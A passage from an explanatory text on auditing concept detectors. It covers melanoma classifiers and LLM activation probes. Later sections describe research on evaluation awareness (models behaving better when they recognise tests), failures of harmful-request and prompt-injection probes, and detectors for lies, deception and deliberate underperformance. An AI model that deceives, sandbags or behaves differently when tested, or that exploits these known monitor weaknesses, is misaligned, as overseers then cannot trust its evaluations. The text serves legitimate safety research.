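The language model GPT-3.5-turbo could replace the students. When it judged the post-hoc model's concepts from their names, CBDebug reached 58.3 per cent on Waterbirds. On CelebA, CBDebug raised the worst group's accuracy at recognising hair colour from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent.

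The task was easier than a real audit because the instructions explained shortcut learning and told the students that the list contained some potentially spurious concepts. The unwanted concepts were also named accurately. Anyone can see that "beach" is not part of a bird, but a student or language model reviewing only the names would miss a detector labelled "wheel" that responds to hubcaps. Image patches might not expose it either, for the same reason that heatmaps might not.

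## Melanoma classifiers: testing the audit before trusting it

Dermatologists recognise melanoma partly by named structures visible in magnified images of the skin, so skin-lesion classifiers are a natural subject for concept audits. There is also good reason to audit them, because at least one certified classifier responded strongly to ink.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. They also cropped the images to remove the ink.

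| Pictures | Melanomas detected | Benign moles correctly cleared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The lesions were the same in both sets, so little except the ink can explain the change. Cropping the inked pictures left only 3 false alarms, fewer than in the pictures that never had ink, so something else around the lesion, or its size in the frame, probably also affected the network.

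The researchers suspect that ink was more common in the training pictures of melanomas, perhaps because doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) lists skin markers among the artefacts that can have a medical meaning without affecting the diagnosis. Plasters may be more dangerous than ink, because they appear mostly with benign lesions and could lead a network to miss a melanoma.

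Researchers are still cataloguing such artefacts. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes how annotators hand-traced the ink marks in a large public collection, and *DermArtifactDB* labels ink and six other kinds of artefact, such as hair, rulers and gel bubbles. *CAMEO* (2026) warns that classifiers also learn from the colour of the surrounding skin, and that balanced tests on pictures from the same source don't reveal this.

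An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on ink marks can draw some on the skin and take another picture. Testing whether the classifier uses the same structures as dermatologists is harder, because nobody can add irregular blood vessels to a patient's mole. This test usually requires concept images, which are easy to get wrong.

### The negative images change the concept

Nicolson and colleagues give a formal definition of entanglement. A CAV v for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

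a · v > a′ · v

for all activations a from images with the second concept and a′ from images without it. The wheel vector from the first example, (0.6, 0.8), is entangled with "hubcap", because a loose hubcap scores 4.6 and a typical random photograph 1.4. But the verdict depends on the hubcap images. If all of them show hubcaps on wheels, even a pure wheel vector, (1, 0), counts as entangled, with scores of 4 and 1. With loose hubcaps both scores are 1, and the pure vector passes.

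The researchers built a synthetic dataset called Elements so that they could study entanglement while controlling every correlation. Each picture contains four objects that vary in properties such as colour, shape and texture. In the first version, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, only triangles were red and all of them were. The researchers trained a network on each version. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

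The third result was almost inevitable. The "red" concept images contained only red objects and the "triangle" images only triangles, so in that version both sets consisted of red triangles.

In the second, more informative version, the TCAV scores for "striped", "triangle" and "red" were all high for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to the label. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. That reasoning is weak, because if only triangles were red in the test pictures too, a network that used red would also have classified them all correctly. Pictures of red squares would have shown whether the network used red. Without them, the high score for "red" could come from the concept images, the network or both.

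The researchers then trained a network to recognise melanoma and made CAVs from Derm7pt, a collection of skin lesion images in which experts have labelled structures such as regular and irregular blood vessels. They used 70 images per concept. The negative images were either random or ones in which the experts had marked the structure as absent.

The detectors for medical concepts were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time with random negatives and 60 to 75 per cent with "absent" negatives. But the "absent" negatives also produced an odd pattern, in which opposite concepts often had the most similar vectors. For example, the vector for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels and of zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

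Nicolson and colleagues suggest that opposite concepts had similar directions because they shared the same negative examples. The shared negatives also change what the detector has to learn. Suppose one unit responds to blood vessels and another to irregularity, and their average activations are (2, 1) for irregular vessels, (2, −1) for regular vessels and (0, 0) for lesions without vessels. Measured against lesions without vessels, the two concepts have directions (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. Measured against regular vessels, "irregular" has the direction (0, 2), which represents only irregularity. An auditor who wants to know whether a network distinguishes irregular vessels from regular ones should therefore use regular vessels as the negatives.

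The TCAV scores did not reveal a problem. They were similar for both kinds of negative image, and the irregular structures scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of medical vectors gives meaningful scores. Even an accurate detector did not guarantee a clear result. Detectors for rulers and dark corners were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, but the score for "ruler" pointed in opposite directions in two layers where the detectors were almost equally accurate.

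Repeating the audit on other hospitals' pictures may not expose such problems. Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, audited 48 skin-lesion networks on three collections. The combined scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed between collections by only 0.022 on average. They take this as support for TCAV. But they trained all the concept vectors on Derm7pt and changed only the lesions they scored, so any fault in the concept images would have carried over to all three collections.

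### Generating the same lesion with one structure changed

A better check is to run the audit on a positive control, which is a network trained to use one particular concept. If the audit fails to find that concept, it can't be trusted. Earlier tests of this kind mostly used planted artefacts, such as tags and stripes. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026), Rahman, Islam and colleagues used the structures that dermatologists look for.

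They began with seven structures from a standard checklist, including pigment network (a grid of dark lines), blue-whitish veil (a bluish area under a whitish haze) and regression structures (such as pale areas without blood vessels). They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps, to draw lesions from seven numbers between 0 and 1, one per structure. The training pictures had no expert labels for the structures, so they used labels from a concept bottleneck model instead.

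To audit a classifier, the researchers raise one number from 0 to 1 and keep the other six, the initial noise and the target colour fixed. They then compare the classifier's output for the first and last pictures:

effect = average of [z(x₁) − z(x₀)],

where x₀ and x₁ are the pictures with the number at 0 and at 1, and z is the logit, the classifier's score before conversion to a probability. The method is close in spirit to recolouring the bars, and it relies just as heavily on the generator changing only what it should.

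The generator often changed more than the structure it was meant to change. A second concept model, trained on the experts' labels in Derm7pt, scored the pictures. Four of the seven controls, those for pigment network, vascular structures (blood vessels), pigmentation and regression structures, raised the score for their own structure more than any other control did. But the pigmentation control raised the score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the score for veil by 7.2. A classifier that responds when the researchers raise "pigmentation" may therefore be responding to veil.

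### A positive control for veil with hardly any veil

For the first positive controls, the researchers sorted the training pictures by their machine-made label for a structure and trained a network to distinguish the top quarter from the bottom quarter. They did this once for pigmentation and once for veil. Before running the audit, they decided it would pass only if the right structure produced the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of four starting points, which were different settings of the other six numbers.

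The pigmentation network passed from all four starting points, and the veil network failed from all four. Veil was rare, and only 41 of the 33,126 pictures had a veil label of 0.5 or more. The veil examples were the 1,130 training pictures in the top quarter, so at least 96 per cent of them probably had no veil. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and by −1.12 in pigment network.

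The network had apparently learned to recognise blood vessels and other structures that differed between the groups. This fits the audit results, in which raising either vascular structures or pigmentation increased the network's logit by 4.9, while raising veil increased it by only 1.2. The audit failed the test mainly because the test's expected answer was wrong, although the generator's poor control over veil may have contributed.

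TCAV passed the same test. Its concept images for "veil" were a sample of the roughly 450 training pictures that ranked in the top tenth by the same labels, and at most 41 of those 450 reached 0.5. The concept vector and the network had therefore learned from the same kind of mislabelled pictures, and their results matched. An auditor would be falsely reassured about wheels in the same way if the network and the "wheel" detector had both learned hubcaps.

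### Matching the pictures

Rahman and colleagues then built controls in which the other structures were balanced. They did this for the four structures that the generator controlled best:

1. Take the pictures with high labels for the structure, usually the top quarter, and those in the bottom quarter.
2. Put the labels for the other six structures on a common scale, in standard deviations.
3. For each high picture, find the unused low picture with the same diagnosis that is closest on those six labels.
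4. Keep the pair only if the distance is at most 0.5 (or 1.0 for regression structures, where pairs were scarce).
5. Train a network to tell the high pictures from the low ones.

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the six squared differences. Two pictures that differ by 0.2 standard deviations on every label are 0.49 apart and form a pair, while a difference of 0.25 on every label puts them 0.61 apart, which is too far to pair.

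After matching, the two groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the chosen structure and by at most 0.158 in any other labelled structure. Using the other structures would therefore do little to help a network trained to distinguish these groups. Matching on the diagnosis also prevents the network from learning to recognise melanoma in general.

The researchers trained four networks for each structure and audited them with the generated pictures, TCAV and a linear fit. The linear fit predicts a classifier's logits on real pictures from the second concept model's seven readings and the average colour, and the structure with the largest coefficient is taken as the answer. The last column below shows how well the results agreed between networks of the same design trained from different random starts, where 1 means the same ranking of effects.

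| Method | First veil control | Matched controls recovered | Agreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | Failed | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| TCAV | Passed | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| Linear fit | No rule set | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

The 16 controls are weaker evidence than 16 independent tests would be, because the four networks for each structure learned from the same pairs. Rahman and colleagues treat them as tests of four structures. They also designed the matching after the first test had failed, although they fixed the new rules before seeing the new results.

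TCAV's score may understate what the method can do. In the last layers of two of the network designs, the gradient is the same for every picture, so each run gives exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers for this reason. This problem can explain at most one of the five failures, because the other four were in vision transformers, a different design. Those networks usually base their answer on a single summary vector, but the researchers averaged activations over the whole picture, which may have made the concept vectors less relevant.

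The generator and the matched controls also shared a weakness, because the same concept model had labelled the pictures for both. If it labelled dark hair as pigmentation, for example, the generator would draw dark hair, the control network would detect it, and the audit would pass. The researchers built new controls with labels from the second concept model. The audit recovered all 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation. They could not run the test for regression structures because only 37 training pairs remained, fewer than the minimum of 50.

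This makes a shared labelling error less likely but does not rule it out, because both concept models were trained on Derm7pt. The matching is also only as accurate as the labels. When the researchers checked each set of pairs with the other model's labels, some structures that should have been balanced differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations.

### Networks trained on shuffled diagnoses

Positive controls test whether an audit can find a concept that a network uses. An audit must also avoid finding concepts in a network that has learned nothing about melanoma. To test this, Rahman and colleagues trained a network after shuffling the diagnoses among its training pictures. Such a permuted-label network can still respond to changes in a picture, but not because it has learned what melanoma looks like.

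The first comparison seemed to favour the generated pictures. Their largest effect in the permuted-label network was 0.091 logits, 2.3 per cent of the typical effect in real melanoma classifiers. For TCAV, the figure was 83 per cent, above the 25 per cent limit that the researchers had set.

But the permuted-label network gave nearly the same output for every picture. Its logits had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real classifiers, so any change would look small. An effect of 0.091 is about three-quarters of the permuted-label network's standard deviation. When the researchers divided every effect by the standard deviation of the network's own logits, the figure for the generated pictures rose from 2.3 to 47 per cent, also over the limit.

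One network was not enough, so they trained 17 more. Across all 18, the significance test found a positive effect in 13 per cent of cases. The rule for passing a positive control would have accepted four of the networks as pigmentation detectors and one as a detector of pigment network. Most of the 18 responded more to pigmentation than to any other structure, perhaps because increasing it also changes much else in the image.

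The significance test is too lenient because it treats each generated series of pictures as a separate piece of evidence. With enough series, even a small accidental preference in one network becomes statistically significant. Showing that the preference comes from learning about melanoma would require several networks.

Rahman and colleagues therefore propose a standardised margin:

margin = (effect of the target structure − largest effect of any other structure) / standard deviation of the network's logits.

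By this measure, all eight controls for pigment network, all eight for vascular structures and seven of the eight for pigmentation scored higher than every permuted-label network. The controls for regression structures had margins between −0.06 and 0.04, so their earlier success means little. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results, and they did not run TCAV on the 17 additional networks.

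### Two methods that pass and still disagree

After these checks, the best-supported finding about real melanoma classifiers is that increasing pigmentation raises the melanoma logit. It did so in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection, by 3.12 on average, and in all six trained on another, by 4.01. For the six main classifiers, the average effect was 1.01 standard deviations of their logits, compared with 0.23 for the permuted-label networks. The 95th percentile for those networks was 0.88, so the gap is smaller than the averages suggest.

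It is also uncertain what the classifiers responded to. A later analysis attributed only 3 to 18 per cent of the effect to the accompanying rise in veil. It attributed about as much of the effect to changes in colour as to pigmentation itself. But the measured changes explained only 10 to 29 per cent of the variation in the classifiers' responses to the generated pictures.

For other structures, the linear fit and the generated pictures gave different results, although both had recovered all 16 matched controls. In the six main classifiers, the linear fit ranked vascular structures first and gave regression structures a negative coefficient. With the generated pictures, vascular structures had an average effect of only 0.29 logits, while regression structures had a clearly positive effect of 2.17. The effect of regression structures largely disappeared in the classifiers trained on the second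 collection.

Rahman and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the matching. A matched control learns from pictures in which one structure varies and the others are balanced, so association and cause nearly coincide. The melanoma classifiers learned from pictures in which the structures occur together, so a linear fit has to divide the credit among them. Matched controls therefore can't reveal the main weakness of the linear fit. Its high agreement after retraining doesn't rule out that weakness either, since a method can make the same error every time.

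The generated pictures have the opposite problem, because other structures changed too when the researchers increased vascular structures. They estimate that the vascular change alone added 0.40 to 1.25 logits, while the accompanying drops in other structures subtracted 0.12 to 0.77. These classifiers therefore probably do respond to blood vessels, as the linear fit indicated. For regression structures, the same analysis recovered only two of the four matched controls, so the conflicting signs remain unexplained. Resolving them would probably require a generator that can change one structure at a time, and dermatologists to check that it does.

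## "This is a test" and "this is harmful": concept detectors in language models

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and computes activations for each one, layer by layer. Researchers can train concept detectors, which the papers mostly call probes, on these activations much as they do with photographs. They usually take the activations at the last token of a prompt or average them over an answer. Some of the concepts matter for safety, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is a lie. The positive examples often come from one dataset and the negative examples from another. The probe can then learn any consistent difference between the two datasets, such as layout or vocabulary, instead of the concept, just as a wheel detector can learn hubcaps.

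### Users' questions in exam format

Developers test a language model before they release it, but the results can mislead them if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They often look for it by training a detector to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, and users' messages rarely do, so the detector might learn the layout instead. Devbunova (2026) tested for this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* by varying the context (test or ordinary use) and the format (benchmark or casual) independently.

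| Format | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | ShareGPT messages that another language model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Casual | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |

The benchmark questions were originally about twice as long as the ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova selected messages of matching length. Devbunova trained two detectors on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The standard detector was trained on benchmark questions and unaltered ShareGPT messages, which is the usual comparison, and the paired detector was trained on all four cells. The table shows how many prompts each detector labelled as tests.

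| Detector | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

If the four cells count equally, the standard detector's accuracy is about 51 per cent, almost the same as a wheel detector that responds only to hubcaps. The standard detector responded to the layout of the messages. When they had a formal, academic tone but no benchmark layout, it labelled almost none of them as tests.

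Whether the 94.5 per cent are mistakes depends on what "test" means. Devbunova labels each prompt by where its content came from. But no user typed the rewritten messages, and a person would probably guess that a question with four lettered options came from an exam. If the auditor wants to know whether the model represents a prompt as a test, the standard detector may have been right about many of them. It is clearly wrong only if "test" refers to the prompt's real origin, which can't always be inferred from the prompt.

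### "Test" or "not from ShareGPT"?

The fall from 94.5 to 7.2 per cent could mean that the repair worked, or that the detector learned to recognise ShareGPT messages, including rewritten ones. Either would produce the same results, because all the examples of ordinary use, and none of the tests, derive from ShareGPT. Devbunova kept a fifth of the prompts for testing the paired detector, but these can't separate the two explanations because they came from the same sources as the training prompts.

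Some details of the data strengthen this suspicion. The MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer than the real benchmark questions, so in both formats a short prompt is more likely to be a test. The paired detector also labelled every MuTual line as a test, although the first line of a conversation rarely contains any sign that it is a test.

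Neither detector labelled any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. Researchers use these collections of harmful requests to test safety, so all 920 should count as tests. Devbunova concludes that such detectors are not general-purpose safety monitors. The result also suggests that the paired detector had not learned a general concept of testing.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a follow-up from June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues reused the same four cells, including ShareGPT, but their results do not settle the matter. When they asked open models directly whether the prompts were tests, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts, scored 0.508. Nobody had trained the models on the labels for these cells, so they had no chance to learn that ShareGPT meant ordinary use.

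Nayan and colleagues also trained detectors on separate pairs of prompts and tested them on the four cells, which is a better check on the source problem. For ten Gemma models, the AUROC at the best layer was 0.63 to 0.75. However, they chose the best layer using these same scores, and the average over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. A signal may carry over, but it is much weaker than the paired detector's near-perfect results suggest.

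Their most impressive figure comes from a different set of 400 questions. A detector trained by logistic regression kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after changes to the prompts that reduced the model's own accuracy from 57.5 to as little as 33.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model's internal distinction between tests and ordinary use persists when the format changes. But the changes in this comparison only added the same passage to every prompt, so any accidental difference between the two groups of questions remained, and a detector that relied on it would have done just as well.

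A difference-of-averages detector stayed near chance on these prompts. The researchers take this to rule out a leak of test questions into the training set, but a leak would help that detector far less than logistic regression, which can memorise individual examples.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did replace ShareGPT. They trained their detector on 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested it on messages from WildChat, another collection of users' chats, and prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models. Since the training pairs contained no benchmark questions or users' messages, the detector could not have learned to detect ShareGPT or the exam layout. The test is less convincing because WildChat and MASK differ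 in many ways besides their purpose, and the study had no rewritten messages to separate purpose from format.

The detector's scores also correlated only weakly with a judge's rating of how much awareness of a test each answer showed. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, about what random directions produced. Yet adding the detector's direction to the activations made some models write more often about being tested. In a similar experiment by Nayan and colleagues, adding a direction in three layers lowered Llama's AUROC at recognising tests from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction had almost no effect. These directions evidently influence the models, but a direction that mixed "test" with "benchmark layout" could also influence them.

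Better examples of ordinary use now exist. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) draws 333 transcripts from a wider range of sources, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses programming sessions by staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. Both measure models' statements about being tested, not their activations. Running the paired detector on such transcripts would show whether it recognises ordinary use in general or only ShareGPT conversations.

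### Harmless sentences that set off the alarm

A detector for harmful requests needs little extra compute, because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that such detectors were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out requests from familiar datasets. They then trained detectors on harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from either of two collections, and tested them on new datasets. Across seven models, the detectors correctly labelled 79 to 95 per cent of the harmless requests in Dolly, but only 0 to 31 per cent of the harmful ones in HarmBench and 0 to 43 per cent of those in AdvBench.

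A detector could score zero and still have learned something about harm. Each of these test sets contains only harmful or only harmless requests, so a badly placed threshold alone could cause a zero. The harmful requests might still score higher than the harmless ones, and the auditor could then lower the threshold. Something like this happened with the X-ray networks that ranked images well at a new hospital but used the wrong cut-off. Wang and colleagues report accuracy here, not AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the collapse is due to the threshold.

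To find out what the detectors had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar, as in "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o reword these harmless sentences. The table shows the accuracy of detectors trained on Alpaca and the original harmful requests. In the last two columns, the correct answer is always "harmless".

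| Model | Source of requests | Original | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

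The detectors classified most of the harmless sentences as harmful until GPT-4o reworded them, so the detectors were not responding to harm alone. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the errors to sentence structure, but the replacement words may also have contributed. The researchers had asked for replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, which could make the sentences odd. Rewording would have removed that oddness along with the structure.

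The detectors also made mistakes on natural sentences. XSTest contains safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The detectors labelled 40 to 80 per cent of these questions as harmful.

When the researchers asked the models whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time on each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could therefore recognise harmful requests that the detectors missed. This comparison did not include the altered sentences, so it doesn't show whether the same structures would have misled the models too.

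### What a word count can prove

Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier that uses no activations. It uses the frequencies of words or short phrases to estimate how likely a request is to be harmful. On familiar data, its accuracy was between 84 and 100 per cent, and usually above 95. The researchers see this as a sign that the activation detectors may also rely on surface patterns.

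Two classifiers can be similarly accurate but use different features. Suppose 95 of 100 harmful requests contain an alarming word and none of 100 harmless ones do. A classifier that looks only for those words is right 97.5 per cent of the time. A detector that responds only to harm, but misjudges five unclear requests, is equally accurate. Likewise, a hubcap detector does well on the wheel photographs, but an accurate wheel detector need not use hubcaps.

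The word counts do prove that the test was too easy. Words alone are enough to pass it, so a high score is no evidence that a detector has learned anything deeper. Detectors at the first layer were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, although the model had hardly begun to process the text, and this too shows only that the test was easy. The case against the detectors therefore rests on the altered sentences and on XSTest, where harm and its usual signs do not always occur together.

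*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies attacks in which text from an outside source, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to take over a model. It compares activation detectors with a word-count classifier on attacks, their "clean twins" (the same material without the attack), and harmless look-alikes. Word counts are a more informative baseline on examples like these, because a detector that separates attacks from their clean twins much better than word counts do is probably using more than vocabulary.

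### Truth or obedience?

Researchers have also built detectors for lies and other deception. The detectors' training examples often include lies that a model told, or appeared to tell, because of an instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight such detectors from earlier work and an adapted version of one of them.

The researchers began with 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Three open models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who believes the opposite of the truth, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted the character's answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default. Most of the earlier detectors separated the two kinds of answer well. But the prompt alone was enough to predict the label, since the assistant was always truthful and the characters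 never were. They therefore made a second version in which both answers followed the character's prompt.

Three further tests set correct answers against features that usually accompany them:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a game that awards points for wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more likely continuation.
- **Belief.** The prompt introduces a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
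- **Obedience.** The prompt demands a particular format, such as square brackets, and only the wrong answer follows it. For 7 + 6, the detector has to rank (13) above [11].

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0 means the detector ranked every wrong answer above every correct one. "Separate prompts" is the original version of the character test.

| What the detector learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
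|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Scenes in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
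| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier detectors in the table failed the obedience test. One detector not shown passed it with a score of 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards in the belief test and the original character test.

An AUROC near 0 on the obedience test shows that obedience outweighs truth in the detector, not that the detector ignores truth. Suppose a detector's score is T + αC, where T is 1 for a correct answer, C is 1 for an obedient one, and both are otherwise 0. In this test, every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores α, so the AUROC is 0 whenever α is above 1 and 1 whenever α is below 1. The new detector's perfect AUROC therefore does not prove that obedience has no effect on it, as Klein's example of two detectors with a perfect AUROC also showed.

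Still, the new detector is good evidence that better examples help. It is an ordinary linear classifier, and two-thirds of its training data are simple statements, such as which country a city is in, in positive and negative forms. The rest are questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and they include both obedient wrong answers and disobedient right ones, labelled by correctness. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that a detector trained this way could be expected to pass the three extra tests. Its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because its training data contained no characters. A learned preference for disobedience would not explain its 0.980 with separate prompts, where both right and wrong answers suit their prompts.

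Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" detector was nearly perfect on all three extra tests, yet its AUROC on characters with the same prompt was only 0.171.

### A detector for each kind of deception

A single detector may not work for every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Each statement appeared after both instructions, so its label depended only on the instruction. They trained 2,000 detectors in Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for 2.5 per cent. Results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar.

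They infer that the detectors respond to the intention to deceive and not to the content of a statement. The low figure for facts supports the claim about content, but the claim about intention is less certain, because a detector that had only learned to recognise particular instructions would also depend heavily on their wording.

The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion and forgery. On ten test datasets, a detector with the usual general instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best detector for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the scores. Picking the highest of 16 scores would produce some gain even if the type of deception made no difference.

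Chance doesn't explain all of the gain. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best detector on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for a random choice. They also generated test sets for each type of deception. The matching detector was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 types expected by chance, and it beat the general detector for 12. But an instruction again determined whether the model deceived in these test sets, so a detector of instructions could have done well.

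Natarajan and colleagues regard it as a fault that the general detector also flagged harmless fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of role-play. They count a detector as wrong if it fails to flag false answers from a model playing a flat-earther, reasoning that a falsehood can harm a user whatever the model's reason for producing it. This is a disagreement about the concept, like whether a hubcap is part of a wheel, and the auditor has to settle it before choosing examples.

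### Finding examples and directions that transfer

When a detector fails on new data, the information it needs may still be in the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a detector on role-play scenes and tested it on datasets of three other kinds of deception. The AUROC was 0.874 when a model denied insider trading it had already concealed, 0.706 when it first had to report the trade, and 0.606 when it deliberately did badly at a task. Detectors trained on each of these datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950. Some of their advantage may come from shortcuts in the datasets.

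A further experiment limits that possibility. The researchers took the 100 perpendicular directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They used labelled examples from the new dataset to choose a small subset that would transfer, but always trained the detector on role-play. With about 8 to 15 directions, it did nearly as well as detectors trained on the new data. The role-play examples therefore contained enough information for a better detector than ordinary training had found. Part of the reason may be that a max-margin detector can give weight to a companion feature even when the concept's own signal is sufficient, as Kumar and colleagues had proved.

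An auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception has no labelled examples of it. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each direction from the role-play texts at its two extremes and rate how likely it was to help with other kinds of deception. They kept the 19 directions with the highest rating in two rounds. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 for reporting the trade, which is 78 per cent of the improvement from the labelled search. For deliberate underperformance, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, or 25 per cent of the labelled search's improvement. Choosing the 19 directions with the most variance did much worse on both tasks, which suggests that large variance is a poor predictor of which directions will transfer.

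Another practical problem is that real examples of deception may be rare, even though honest answers are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested detectors for spam emails and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using many more negatives (1,750 emails or 340 answers) gave better results than using equal numbers of positives and negatives. For the five best detectors, AUROC rose by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

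Artificial examples helped in moderation. Using a language model to double the number of spam examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. When the artificial examples outnumbered the real ones by ten or twenty to one, performance fell. The researchers suspect that the detectors had begun to learn the language model's style, which would be a spurious correlation introduced by the auditor.

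The case for a handful of examples is strongest when the new texts resemble the old ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested the email detectors on spam text messages. With few positive examples, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012, and the share of spam the detectors caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent fell by 3 percentage points.

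## Checking a concept before an audit: the wheel worked through

Before relying on a wheel detector, an auditor can test it with the procedure below, which combines checks from several of the studies already described. Klein comes closest to recommending the whole procedure. Klein says that anyone who claims a direction measures a concept should name the features likely to appear with that concept, test whether the score depends on them and, where possible, edit each one alone.

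1. Write down what counts as a wheel.
2. List what accompanies wheels in the images.
3. Collect negative images that contain those companions.
4. Build a crossed test set and run the detector on it.
5. Edit one feature at a time.
6. Run controls.
7. Decide whether to use the detector, repair it or give up the audit.

All the numbers about wheels and hubcaps below are invented. The auditor has a detector like the one in the opening example, trained on ordinary photographs.

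### The definition and the tally

The auditor defines a wheel as a rim made to turn on a vehicle's axle and bear its load, with or without a tyre or hubcap. This includes wagon wheels and spare wheels but excludes steering wheels, loose tyres and loose hubcaps. Two people then label the same 100 pictures separately. If they disagree about 15, and 12 of those show a wheel half hidden by a mudguard, the definition needs a rule for partly hidden wheels. This step can show that people mean different things by "wheel", but it doesn't test the detector.

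Next, the auditor counts what else the pictures show.

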